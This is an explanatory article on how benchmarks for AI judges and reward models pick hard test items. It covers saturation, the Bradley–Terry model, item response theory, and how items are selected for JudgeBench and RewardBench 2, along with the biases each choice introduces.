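# Selecting hard test items for AI judges and reward models, and the biases this introduces

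## What judge benchmarks measure and why their makers look for hard items

An AI judge is a language model that reads a question and two or more answers, then either scores each answer or picks the best one. Developers use judges to compare chatbots because paying people to read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. They train reward models, which do a similar job, on records of which answers people or other models preferred. A reward model scores each answer without seeing the others, and the answer with the highest score is treated as the best. Developers use these scores as the training signal when they tune a language model toward preferred behaviour, and to pick the best of several candidate answers before a user sees any of them. A model can therefore learn from a bad judge's mistakes, which does more damage than wrong grades alone.

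A judge benchmark tests AI judges on a fixed set of questions with answers whose order of quality is already known. The judge must recover that order. Many benchmark makers now deliberately fill their benchmarks with hard questions, and how they pick them affects both the scores and the ranking of the judges.

### Items, accuracy and guessing

An item is one test question for a judge, consisting of a prompt, two or more answers, and a label for the best answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from school geometry. The prompt gives a triangle's angles as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. One answer works through the angles and concludes that the triangle is acute and scalene. Another is just as orderly but concludes that the triangle is obtuse, wrongly stating that 80° is greater than 90°. The first answer is labeled best, and a judge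 passes if it picks that answer.

A judge's benchmark score depends on both the model and its instructions, which vary a good deal. The simplest prompt in *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tells the model to reply only with "Output (a)" or "Output (b)". A longer one has the model write its own answer first, compare both candidates against it, and choose among five verdicts, from a clear win for one side through a tie to a clear win for the other. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the longer prompt raised the score from 50.9% to 56.6% on the same items.

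Judge benchmarks usually report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the answer labelled better. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) scored reward models this way on nearly 3,000 pairs of one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer. Random guessing scores 50% on such a test, but only 25% when each item has four answers and one is correct, as in most of RewardBench 2.

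Small changes in the scoring rule can change the score a judge gets without being able to tell which answer is right. Judges often favour the first or second answer shown, so Tan and colleagues showed each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. They counted a success only if the judge chose the right answer both times, or chose it once and declared a tie the other time. Under this rule, a judge that picks at random each time gets 25%, and one that always picks the first answer gets zero. A third judge, which picks an answer at random and keeps that choice when the order is reversed, gets 50%. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's score of 50.9% as no better than random guessing, but this is true only in comparison with the third judge.

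### The Bradley–Terry model

Most work on reward models rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give every answer a quality $q$ on a common scale. The chance that answer $i$ beats answer $j$ is then the logistic function of their quality gap:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_i - q_j)}}$$

A quality gap of zero gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Adding ten to every quality leaves these probabilities unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference. Developers train a reward model by adjusting its scores until the formula, applied to the differences between them, predicts which answers people chose.

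The formula also explains why the choice of items affects a judge's score so much. Nearly every competent judge scores in the nineties on a test made up of pairs with wide quality gaps. If the test is made up of close calls, meaning pairs with a small quality gap, the same judges' scores fall toward 50%, even though the judges are no worse. The formula does not allow scores below 50%, however narrow the gap, but real judges do score below 50% on some kinds of item, as a later case shows.

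### Saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and the differences between their scores are too small to distinguish from chance. If the top models' scores cluster well below the ceiling, they call it stagnation. By their index, 29 of 60 widely used language-model benchmarks showed high or very high saturation.

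In spring 2026, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026, *Reliability without Validity*) ran 21 judges on 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, and 15 of them scored above 90%. The judges in second to eighth place were within 0.7 percentage points of each other, or about 21 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4, in second place, missed about 167 pairs, and Claude Haiku 4.5, in eighth, missed about 188. Even if they never missed the same pair, both got about 2,626 pairs right, or 88% of the test, so their order depends entirely on the remaining pairs.

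It is also a shaky order. The standard error of an accuracy $s$ on $n$ items is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$, which comes to about 0.43 points for a score of 94% here. For the difference between two such scores it is about 0.6 points, nearly as large as the spread across all seven places. (The true figure is somewhat smaller, because the judges answer the same pairs and some of the luck cancels out.)

Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is not always a fault. If a test is meant to confirm that a judge can tell working code from broken code, and every candidate can, then the test has served its purpose. By 2024 the best reward models had reached 97% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, but Tan and colleagues suspected that this was because developers had trained on some of the same material. Whatever the cause, saturated scores are little help to someone choosing between the leading judges.

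The obvious remedy is to use harder items, and these do spread judges' scores further apart. Norman and colleagues ran the same 21 judges on JudgeBench, which has only 350 pairs, and found a gap of 12.5 points, or about 44 pairs, between second and eighth place. That is twice as many pairs as separate those places on RewardBench, which is more than eight times as large. The scores may not stay spread out for long, though. The best judge in that comparison scored 96% on JudgeBench, about a year and a half after Tan and colleagues introduced it as a test that strong models could barely pass. Part of the rise comes from scoring, since Norman and colleagues counted only one showing of each pair in their accuracy figures. GPT-4o scores 66.7% by their method.

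### How much harder is the harder test?

RewardBench 2 is the best-known attempt to restore some room for scores to improve. Malik and colleagues gathered mostly new prompts for it and report that models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. Part of that drop comes from the change in format from two answers to four, which would lower scores even if the material were no harder.

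One reward model that Malik and colleagues trained from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 88.9% on RewardBench and 72.6% on RewardBench 2. If the model identifies the correct answer on a share $k$ of the items and picks at random on the rest, its score on two-answer items is $k + (1-k)/2$, which equals 88.9% when $k$ is about 0.78. On four-answer items of the same difficulty, it would score $k + (1-k)/4$, or about 83%. So roughly a third of the drop would come from the lower chance of picking the correct answer at random.

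Suppose instead that every item has the same quality gap. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 88.9% accuracy means that the right answer beats a wrong one with odds of 8 to 1. Against three equally bad rivals, the standard extension of the formula gives a success rate of 8/(8+3), or 72.7%. That is almost exactly the model's score, so under this assumption the material need not be any harder.

Neither assumption is realistic. Items in a real test have unequal gaps, which pushes the expected score up from 73% toward 83%. The two benchmarks also average their sections differently, and one section of RewardBench 2, on questions with several equally good answers, does not use plain accuracy. The calculation is still good enough to show that the format could account for anything from a third of the headline drop to nearly all of it. Some of the new material does look hard. Among the 21 leading models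 that Malik and colleagues list, scores range from 35% to 66% on spotting the one answer that obeys a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". Most of these models exceed 90% on picking the one answer that stays on topic.

### Four things "hard" can mean

So far, "hard" has meant whatever lowers scores. Benchmark makers use the word in at least four senses, and a set of items that is hard in one sense can be easy in another.

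The sense of "hard" closest to the Bradley–Terry model is a small gap in quality between two answers. Lambert and colleagues took chat answers from MT-Bench, an older benchmark whose answers are rated from 1 to 10, and sorted pairs of them by the difference in rating. Their easy pairs matched an answer rated 10 with one rated 1, and their hard pairs matched a 7 or 8 with a 5 or 6.

In a second sense, an item is hard because its question is hard to answer. Tan and colleagues took their questions from college-level exams, logic puzzles, and mathematics and programming contests. They reasoned that a model that cannot reliably answer a question will also struggle to tell its own right answers from its wrong ones. The overall results fit this reasoning well, with GPT-4o solving 54.6% of the questions and judging 56.6% of the pairs correctly. The results for individual subjects fit it less well.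 Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the coding problems but judged only 64% of the coding pairs correctly, even though guessing is much more likely to succeed in judging than in coding. In mathematics, GPT-4o solved 59% of the problems and judged 75% of the pairs correctly. The subsets are small (42 coding pairs and 56 mathematics pairs), but all four models compared were better at solving than judging in coding, and better at judging than solving in mathematics.

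Third, an item can be hard in the empirical sense that few of the tested judges get it right. This kind of hardness is the easiest to measure, but it depends entirely on which judges were tested and when.

Finally, human annotators may disagree about which answer is better. Lambert and colleagues note that this disagreement limits accuracy on several older sets of human preferences to 60 to 70%. No judge can consistently match labels that a different group of annotators would have assigned differently. Annotators may disagree because their tastes differ, or because they lack the time or expertise to check a difficult proof. Tan and colleagues were worried about the latter.

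Two reward models tested in the original RewardBench show how much these senses can differ. Starling-RM-34B is a conventional reward model. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat is a chat model that Lambert and colleagues used as a reward model by computing scores from the probabilities it assigns to each answer's words. The first row of the table covers the MT-Bench pairs with a small quality gap. The second covers pairs from the instruction-following benchmark LLMBar in which the rejected answer reads well but responds to a slightly different prompt.

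| Pairs | Number | Starling-RM-34B | Qwen1.5-14B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar ratings (MT-Bench Hard) | 37 | 91.9% | 67.6% |
| Answer to a neighbouring prompt (LLMBar Neighbor) | 134 | 31.3% | 83.6% |

Starling did well on the close calls but failed on the neighbouring prompts, where a careful reader can easily pick the better answer because only one of the two addresses the question. A judge that couldn't tell the answers apart would have scored around 50% on these prompts. Starling scored 31.3%, so it must have been rewarding some feature that the wrong answers had more of. That feature could plausibly be fluent style, but the scores alone cannot confirm this. Qwen showed the opposite pattern, doing relatively well on the neighbouring prompts and worse on the close calls.

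If a benchmark maker pooled these 171 pairs and kept only the ones that Starling gets wrong, the hard subset would contain 92 neighbouring-prompt pairs and 3 close calls. If the maker used Qwen instead, the subset would contain 22 neighbouring-prompt pairs and 12 close calls. Both subsets could accurately be called "hard", but they would test quite different skills.

A judge's rank can depend on which items are in the test. In the comparison by Norman and colleagues, who rank judges by agreement corrected for chance, Llama 3.3 70B came 5th of 21 on MT-Bench, 17th on RewardBench and 20th on JudgeBench. These tests differ in more than difficulty, since MT-Bench's labels record what people preferred and JudgeBench's record which answer was correct. But selecting hard items from a single pool also changes the test, often without the selector meaning to change what it measures, and it is then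 unclear what a higher rank means.

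## How to measure an item's difficulty and discrimination

To pick hard items from a pool of candidates, a benchmark maker first needs to measure how hard each one is. Most methods start with a panel of judges answering every item, which produces a grid of right and wrong answers with a row for each judge and a column for each item.

### Success rates and correlations

The simplest measure of difficulty is the share of judges that get an item right. Shares from different formats are not directly comparable, because guessing succeeds more often on an item with two answers than on one with four. The formula $(s-c)/(1-c)$, where $s$ is the share and $c$ is the guessing rate, corrects for this by giving 0 for pure guessing and 1 for full success. A share of 60% becomes 0.20 for a two-answer item and 0.47 for a four-answer item.

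The success share also doesn't show which judges passed the item. Suppose six judges score 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 65% and 60% on the rest of a test, and half of them pass each of three more items. The three strongest judges pass item X, the three weakest pass item Y, and the judges that scored 90%, 70% and 65% pass item Z. All three items have a success share of 50%, but the correlation between passing the item and scoring well elsewhere is 0.93 for X, −0.93 for Y and zero for Z. Item X separates strong judges from weak ones. The results on Z could be luck, or Z could test a skill that the other items don't. A strongly negative correlation like Y's suggests that the official answer may be wrong.

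In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) ran 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, including RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. They dropped 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer and 137 on which the most common answer was tied or invalid. For each of the remaining 19,164, they computed the correlation between a model's success on the item and its accuracy on the other items in the same subset. The item itself is excluded from that accuracy because an item always correlates a little with a total that includes it. About 15% of the items had a correlation of 0.2 or less.

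### A curve for each item

An item's success share depends on the panel of judges. If stronger judges replace the weaker ones, nearly every item looks easier, though the items are the same. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, is meant to separate the items' properties from the judges' abilities by estimating both together. The simplest IRT model, the Rasch model, gives each judge an ability $\theta$ and each item a difficulty $b$, and the chance of success is the logistic function of $\theta - b$. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a judge and an item in place of the two answers.

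Three more numbers per item turn this into the four-parameter model:

$$P = c + (d-c)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The curve of $P$ against ability is S-shaped and rises from a floor $c$ to a ceiling $d$. The difficulty $b$ is the ability at which $P$ is halfway between $c$ and $d$. When the ceiling is 1, a judge whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds 75% of the time on a pair with a floor of 0.5 and 62.5% of the time on a four-answer item with a floor of 0.25. The success rate is 50% only if guessing never works.

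The discrimination $a$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Its slope at the halfway point is $a(d-c)/4$, so the floor of 0.5 on a pair halves the slope. Fixing $a$ at one value for every item means assuming that all items separate strong judges from weak ones equally sharply. Items with the same floor and ceiling then have the same order of difficulty for every judge.

When $a$ varies between items, their curves can cross. For example, one pair might have $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, and another $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.5$. A weak judge (ability −2) judges the first pair correctly 51% of the time and the second 61%. A strong judge (ability 2) judges the first correctly 99% of the time and the second 84%. A benchmark maker who keeps the items with the lowest success rate would therefore keep the first pair after testing weak judges and the second after testing strong ones.

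Setting the floor $c$ to zero assumes that a judge with no ability always fails, but on pairs a judge who guesses passes about half the time. If every judge on the panel is guessing, a model without a floor will estimate the item's difficulty to be near the panel's average ability, although the item is too hard for all of them. A floor near 0.5 is rare in human exams, where it is typically below 0.3, according to a teaching module from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME, 2025).

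Setting $c$ to the guessing rate is better, but it assumes that no wrong answer is especially tempting. A tempting wrong answer can lower the success rate below chance, as probably happened with Starling on the neighbouring prompts. Land and Bikel therefore fixed $c$ at 1/2 or 1/4 only while they estimated the models' abilities, then let it vary from item to item.

Fixing the ceiling $d$ at 1 means assuming that a strong enough judge always agrees with the label. Land and Bikel let $d$ vary too, and their method for finding wrong labels relies on this.

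Software fits any of these models by searching for the abilities and item parameters that make the observed grid most probable. This assumes that a single ability accounts for each judge's results, and that once that ability and the item parameters are known, one result doesn't help predict another. In the Rasch model, a judge's estimated ability depends only on how many items it got right. If the model lets discrimination vary, success on a sharply discriminating item counts more. If it also includes a guessing floor, success on an item far beyond the judge's ability counts for almost nothing, because it was probably a lucky guess.

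### How much one answer shows about ability

Some items narrow down a judge's ability much more than others, and the curve shows which. If a judge's ability rises by a small amount, its chance of success rises by that amount times the slope of the curve, $P'$. A single right or wrong answer is a noisy reading of $P$, with variance $P(1-P)$. Statisticians combine the two in a quantity called Fisher information:

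$$I = \frac{(P')^2}{P(1-P)}$$

Take the ceiling as 1 and write $L$ for the logistic part of the curve, so that $L = (P-c)/(1-c)$. The slope is $a(1-c)L(1-L)$. Since $1-P = (1-c)(1-L)$, this simplifies to $aL(1-P)$, and the information becomes

$$I = a^2\left(\frac{P-c}{1-c}\right)^2\frac{1-P}{P}$$

RDocumentation, a reference site for the statistics language R, gives the same formula. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of a judge's estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information.

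When ability equals difficulty, $L$ is 1/2 and $P$ is $(1+c)/2$, so the information is $\frac{a^2}{4}\cdot\frac{1-c}{1+c}$. This is $0.25a^2$ for an item with no guessing, $0.15a^2$ for one with four answers and about $0.083a^2$ for a pair. Three pairs therefore give as much information as one item without guessing, if all of them discriminate equally well.

With a guessing floor, though, an item is not at its most informative when ability equals difficulty. Chang and Ying (2009), in *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models*, give the best point, which they credit to the psychometrician Frederic Lord. Write $x$ for $e^{a(\theta-b)}$. The information is then $(1-c)a^2x^2$ divided by $(c+x)(1+x)^2$, and setting its derivative to zero leaves a short equation:

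$$x^2 - x - 2c = 0$$

For a pair, $c$ is 0.5 and the positive solution is 1.618, the golden ratio. This makes $L$ equal to 0.618 and $P$ equal to 0.809. A pair is therefore most informative about a judge that gets it right about 81% of the time. For a four-answer item the best success rate is 68%, and without guessing it is 50%. (Magis (2013), in *A Note on the Item Information Function of the Four-Parameter Logistic Model*, extended Lord's result to items with a ceiling below 1.)

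The table gives the information from one answer, in units of $a^2$, for a judge with the chance of success in the first column.

| Judge's chance of success | Two answers | Four answers | No guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.111 | 0.250 |
| 55% | 0.008 | 0.131 | 0.248 |
| 60% | 0.027 | 0.145 | 0.240 |
| 75% | 0.083 | 0.148 | 0.188 |
| 81% | 0.090 | 0.131 | 0.154 |
| 90% | 0.071 | 0.083 | 0.090 |
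| 95% | 0.043 | 0.046 | 0.048 |

A pair becomes less informative much faster as it gets harder than as it gets easier. A judge that gets a pair right 55% of the time is mostly guessing, so its right answers are poor evidence that it knows anything. A pair that the judge gets right 95% of the time, which most benchmark makers would throw out as too easy, is five times as informative as the 55% pair.

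Suppose a test has 350 pairs, the size of JudgeBench, all with a discrimination of 1. The standard error of a judge's estimated ability is about 0.18 if the judge has an 81% chance of judging each pair correctly, but 0.59 if it has a 55% chance. If abilities in the panel have a standard deviation of 1, a standard error of 0.59 is too large to separate most judges. A test this hard may still be worth building, since the same pairs become informative once judges improve, but it ranks current judges poorly.

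High discrimination can outweigh this, because information grows with the square of discrimination. A pair with $a = 2$ that a judge gets right 60% of the time gives 0.107 units of information, more than the maximum for a pair with $a = 1$. But very discriminating items are useful only over a narrow range of ability. A pair with $a = 4$ gives 1.33 for a judge whose ability matches its difficulty and 0.005 for a judge one unit weaker.

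In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used information to choose items suited to each model during the test. They fitted discrimination and difficulty to the results of 102 language models and left out the floor, so in their formula information peaks at a 50% chance of success. Several of their benchmarks, including MMLU, are multiple-choice, and for these the calculation above suggests choosing somewhat easier items. They also found that many low-discrimination items had wrong labels.

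### Too few judges

Only the difference between ability and difficulty enters the formula, so one answer gives as much information about the item's difficulty as about the judge's ability. But a judge answers hundreds or thousands of items, while an item gets only one answer from each judge. With 17 judges, the information about a pair's difficulty is at most $17 \times 0.090a^2$, or about $1.5a^2$, so the standard error is at least 0.8 when $a$ is 1. Even this assumes that the judges' abilities are known exactly and that all of them are at the point on the curve where an answer gives the most information. With the 114 judges that Land and Bikel used, the minimum is 0.31.

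In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) measured this imbalance on real data. They had 17 openly available models grade students' short answers to science questions, and fitted a version of the Rasch model. When they split the student answers into random halves and fitted each half separately, the two sets of ability estimates correlated at more than 0.99. When they split the panel of models instead, the two sets of difficulty estimates correlated at only 0.79. The usual correction for the full panel's larger size raises this to about 0.88. That is good enough to study what hard items have in common, but many items near a difficulty cut-off would be misclassified.

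These researchers did not estimate discrimination, because it would have added another number for every student answer. Discrimination estimates from a small panel of models tend to be unreliable. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, a 2026 paper on following several instructions together, a fit with discrimination on 15 models failed to converge. Its difficulties ran from −31.9 to 25.2, while most analysts would expect values within a few units of zero. A simpler fit without discrimination converged on the same data and ranked the models in the same order. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) reports that ordinary IRT with 50 models gave unusable estimates of both difficulty and discrimination. If nearly every model fails an item, the data show that it is hard but not how hard, and its estimated difficulty can grow without limit. This is a problem for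 anyone building a hard subset, because these are the items they want to rank.

There is no agreed minimum number of judges, or even of people for human tests. *Item response theory modelling of the trait emotional intelligence questionnaire-short form*, a study of a Swedish questionnaire, cites about 100 people as often adequate for a Rasch model and about 500 as one recommendation for models with more parameters, though others accept 200 or fewer. Few judge panels are this large. Larger collections exist for general benchmarks. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one project, Metabench, that used more than 5,000 records of model results.

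With a small panel, analysts have to add assumptions of their own. Land and Bikel estimated one discrimination per subset in their first stage and confined every difficulty to between −2 and 2. Such bounds prevent extreme estimates, but they give all items harder than the limit the same value. *Latency-Response Theory Model* instead adds the length of each model's written reasoning as a second measurement, which made estimation possible with 50 models.

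### Judges that fail together

Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. A common formula for the effective number of independent judges is $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.206 among ten judges on 1,133 RewardBench pairs, which makes them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, any number of similar judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391, which makes its nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole set would have been less than one.

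These figures overstate the problem for IRT. Some items are harder than others, so judges will tend to fail on the same ones even if they have nothing else in common, and IRT's difficulty parameter accounts for this. The problem is any correlation that remains after accounting for difficulty. If half the panel acquired the same weakness from similar training data, an item that triggers it will get a high difficulty estimate, although a judge without the weakness would find the item easy. If the whole panel has the weakness, the grid alone cannot distinguish it from a hard item.

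Near-copies are easier to deal with. Land and Bikel chose their 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more. Mixing model families gives limited protection, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that shared errors persisted across families, prompt styles and training seeds. Items can also be related. Cong and colleagues studied grading with many student answers to each question, so a model that misunderstood a question could misgrade all of its answers. To account for this, they added a term for each combination of model and question.

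### A scale that depends on the panel

Difficulty has no natural zero or unit. The predicted chances stay the same if you add 5 to every ability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every discrimination. Analysts therefore have to choose a scale. Land and Bikel set the average ability of their models to zero and the standard deviation to 1, so a difficulty of 1 means one standard deviation above the average model in that panel.

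If someone repeats the exercise two years later with judges that are one unit stronger on average and equally spread out in ability, an item that had a difficulty of 1 will have a difficulty of 0, even though neither the item nor any given judge's performance on it has changed. The difficulties reported for two benchmarks are comparable only if the two fits share some judges or items, which an analyst can use to line up the scales.

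Aligning the scales corrects for a shift or a stretch, but not for new judges finding different things hard. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, a November 2026 paper on multilingual tests, fitted its items on models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and warns that the order of difficulty might be different for larger models. A single ability scale also cannot represent the difference between judges like Starling and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, which found opposite kinds of pairs hard.

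### Do people and AI judges find the same cases hard?

Benchmark makers often treat disagreement among human annotators as a sign that an item will also be hard for AI judges. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar assumption on SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers had already rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. In the study, 17 openly available models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters rated the same summaries on the same scale.

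They fitted an extended Rasch model to the people and to the AI judges separately. In this model, the log odds of a rating $k+1$ over a rating $k$ are

$$\theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_k$$

where $\theta_i$ is now the quality of summary $i$, $\rho_r$ is the strictness of the rater, $\delta_d$ is how hard it is to score well on dimension $d$, and $\tau_k$ is the height of the step between the two ratings. The fitted model gives an expected rating for every case. Cong and colleagues define the residual hardness of a summary on one dimension as the average distance between the raters' actual and expected ratings, ignoring sign. It is a measure of how far the ratings stray from the model, and they warn against reading it as an IRT difficulty.

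The two panels agreed moderately about quality (rank correlation 0.37) but barely agreed about residual hardness (0.09 across the 6,400 combinations of summary and dimension). Weak models did not cause the low agreement about hardness. When the researchers kept only the three experts and the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but the correlation for hardness stayed at 0.09.

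The mismatch had a pattern. Cong and colleagues called a case hard for a panel if its residual hardness was above that panel's median.

| Dimension | Hard for people | Hard for AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

They suggest that consistency is hard for the models because it means checking each claim against the article, while people may apply more varied standards to coherence.

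The correlation of 0.09 is less striking than it looks, because residual hardness is an average over only 8 or 17 raters and noise in both measurements pulls the correlation toward zero. If half the variation in each panel's hardness were noise, the true correlation would be about 0.18. Roughly three quarters would have to be noise for the true correlation to match the 0.37 for quality.

The other problem is that the model gives each summary a single quality value for all four dimensions. A fluent summary with a false claim should get a high rating for fluency and a low one for consistency. Those ratings are far from the model's predictions even if every rater agrees on them, so the case counts as hard. Cong and colleagues found that hardness was strongly linked to disagreement among human raters, but less strongly to disagreement among AI judges. The AI judges' "hard" cases therefore probably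 include some on which they agreed.

Still, the result gives little support for using human disagreement to estimate how hard an item is for AI judges, at least for summaries and models of this size, so benchmark makers have to measure that difficulty by testing AI judges.

### Treating prompts as items

A judge's results also depend on its instructions, and IRT can measure that too. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, turned the usual arrangement around. The answers being rated take the place of the test-takers, with a hidden quality $\theta_j$ instead of an ability, and different wordings of the judge's prompt take the place of the items. They used the graded-response model, which extends the two-parameter curve to ratings:

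$$P(\text{rating} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j-\beta_{pk})}}$$

Each prompt wording $p$ has its own discrimination $\alpha_p$ and thresholds $\beta_{pk}$, which are how good an answer has to be to reach each rating. Choi and colleagues tested seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the original prompt and three lightly edited versions: one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms.

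They computed two measures for each judge, prompt consistency and marginal reliability. For prompt consistency, they measured how much estimated quality varied among answers with the same rating, then compared this spread across the four wordings. They accept a judge if the standard deviation of the spread across wordings is less than 10% of its mean. A judge that was equally erratic under all four wordings would pass this test, so the second measure is also needed. Marginal reliability is the share of variance in the quality estimates that reflects real differences between answers, and they require at least 0.7.

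The two measures detect different faults. On SummEval's consistency ratings, GPT-4o passed both, with 0.05 for variation between wordings and 0.91 for reliability. GPT-4o-mini had a reliability of 0.88, but its spread differed by 92% between wordings. Gemini 2.5 Flash varied little between wordings, at 0.07, but its reliability was only 0.55. None of the seven judges passed on every criterion that Choi and colleagues tried. Some of the unreliability came from the rating scale. When judges rated the naturalness of chatbot replies, moving from a three-point to a five-point scale raised reliability from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95.

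The method covers only ratings, so it does not apply directly to the pairs that make up most judge benchmarks. Its reliability figure also depends on which answers the judge rates. GPT-4o's reliability of 0.92 for relevance on SummEval means real differences make up 92% of the variance and error makes up 8%. If someone kept only answers of similar quality, so that the real differences had half the spread and a quarter of the variance, the same error would give a reliability of 23/(23+8), or 0.74.

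## How hard items are chosen in practice

Few benchmark makers fit an IRT model before choosing items. Most use a quicker measure of difficulty, such as whether a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly, whether a small judge picks the wrong answer, or whether the prompt looks demanding. These measures select different items, and some discard far more of the pool than others.

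### Building close pairs

JudgeBench starts from exam and contest questions whose answers a program can check. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times and graded every answer. They dropped a question if all the answers were right or all were wrong. For each remaining question, they paired a right answer with a wrong one.

Tan and colleagues took both the right and the wrong answers from the same model. They decided against using two models, which would have been simpler, because a weak model's mistakes may be too easy to spot and a judge might recognise a model's style and never check the answer. Using one model also removed length as a clue. The right answers average 562 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and the wrong ones 561.

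The automatic checker rejected some correct answers for small formatting faults, which a judge could learn to spot without knowing anything about the subject. Tan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers as well, and threw out any answer on which the two graders disagreed.

For the knowledge section, Tan and colleagues drew 100 questions from each of 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a college-level multiple-choice test. GPT-4o gave both right and wrong answers to 347 (25%) of these 1,400 questions, and the researchers randomly selected 11 pairs per subject, for a total of 154. They got another 42 pairs from a collection of more than 300 programming problems. They also built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, for which only 233 of the 1,400 knowledge questions qualified.

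What this procedure selects for is inconsistency. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the chance that $k$ independent answers include at least one right and one wrong is

$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

With five answers, a question's chance of surviving is 94% if the model gets it right half the time, 41% if it gets it right 90% of the time, and 5% if it gets it right either 99% or 1% of the time. JudgeBench therefore leaves out most of the questions that GPT-4o almost always or almost never got right. Its questions are near the limit of what a 2024 model could do, which is probably part of the reason later judges caught up with it so quickly.

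The set does separate judges. When Tan and colleagues ran five models with the same prompt on JudgeBench and several older benchmarks, JudgeBench had the lowest top score, at 64%, and a gap of 31 points between the best and worst model. They also checked whether 154 knowledge pairs were enough by expanding that section to 770. The six models they tested kept the same order. On the original pairs, Llama 3.1 70B had been ahead of GPT-4o by a single pair, and on the larger set it was ahead by 47. (The larger set extends the smaller one, so the two orders are not fully independent.)

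Malik and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach for the maths section of RewardBench 2. Eight models each wrote five answers to every prompt, giving 40 answers per prompt. The most common final answer became the reference, a small Llama model marked which answers matched it, and each item combined one matching answer with three that didn't. Neither the vote nor the Llama grader was fully reliable, so the team checked all 183 items by hand.

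A prompt doesn't have to be very hard to pass this test. If each of the 40 answers has an independent 95% chance of being right, about a third of prompts will still produce at least three wrong answers. The pool included models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and many of the wrong answers presumably came from those, which Tan and colleagues wanted to avoid. Malik and colleagues used answers from several models because they found that reward models give slightly higher scores to answers from the model they were built on, so using a single model would give some reward models an advantage.

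The section on precise instructions is an exception because all four answers to a prompt come from the same model. If they came from different models, an item might pair a good answer that breaks the instruction with a poor one that follows it, and it wouldn't be clear which should win.

In the section on factual accuracy, filtering probably made the test easier. GPT-4o sorted answers into accurate and inaccurate ones, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of each four. To guard against wrong labels, Malik and colleagues discarded the items on which the two models disagreed. This removed around 30% of the items, and those that divide two strong judges are likely to be harder than average. Across all sections, the number of prompts fell from about 3,000 to 1,865.

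Scores on the old and new benchmarks had a correlation of 0.97 across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues had trained themselves. Three of these models were deliberately bad, trained on preferences with the labels flipped, and such outliers inflate a correlation. Without them, the correlation calculated from the published scores is still about 0.90. It was weaker for reward models from other developers, and Malik and colleagues suspect that some of those had become tuned to the original RewardBench. If so, part of the new benchmark's benefit comes from its prompts being new, and would have appeared even if they had been no harder.

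RM-Bench (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) makes pairs close by editing the answers. It takes its prompts from the original RewardBench and pairs correct answers with ones that contain subtle errors. It also varies the style and length of both, so a short, plain correct answer can be paired with a long, neatly formatted wrong one. Such a pair is hard because the answers differ little in content and the style biases the judge toward the wrong one. A judge that favours formatting can therefore score well below 50%, as Starling did on the neighbouring prompts. Because the content stays fixed while the style changes, the benchmark can show which of the two makes a pair hard.

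### Filtering by model failure

A benchmark maker who already has a large pool of labelled pairs can run some judges on it and keep the pairs they get wrong. The general idea is older than AI judges. The AFLite algorithm, for example, removes items that simple classifiers can solve. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to judges that process images as well as text.

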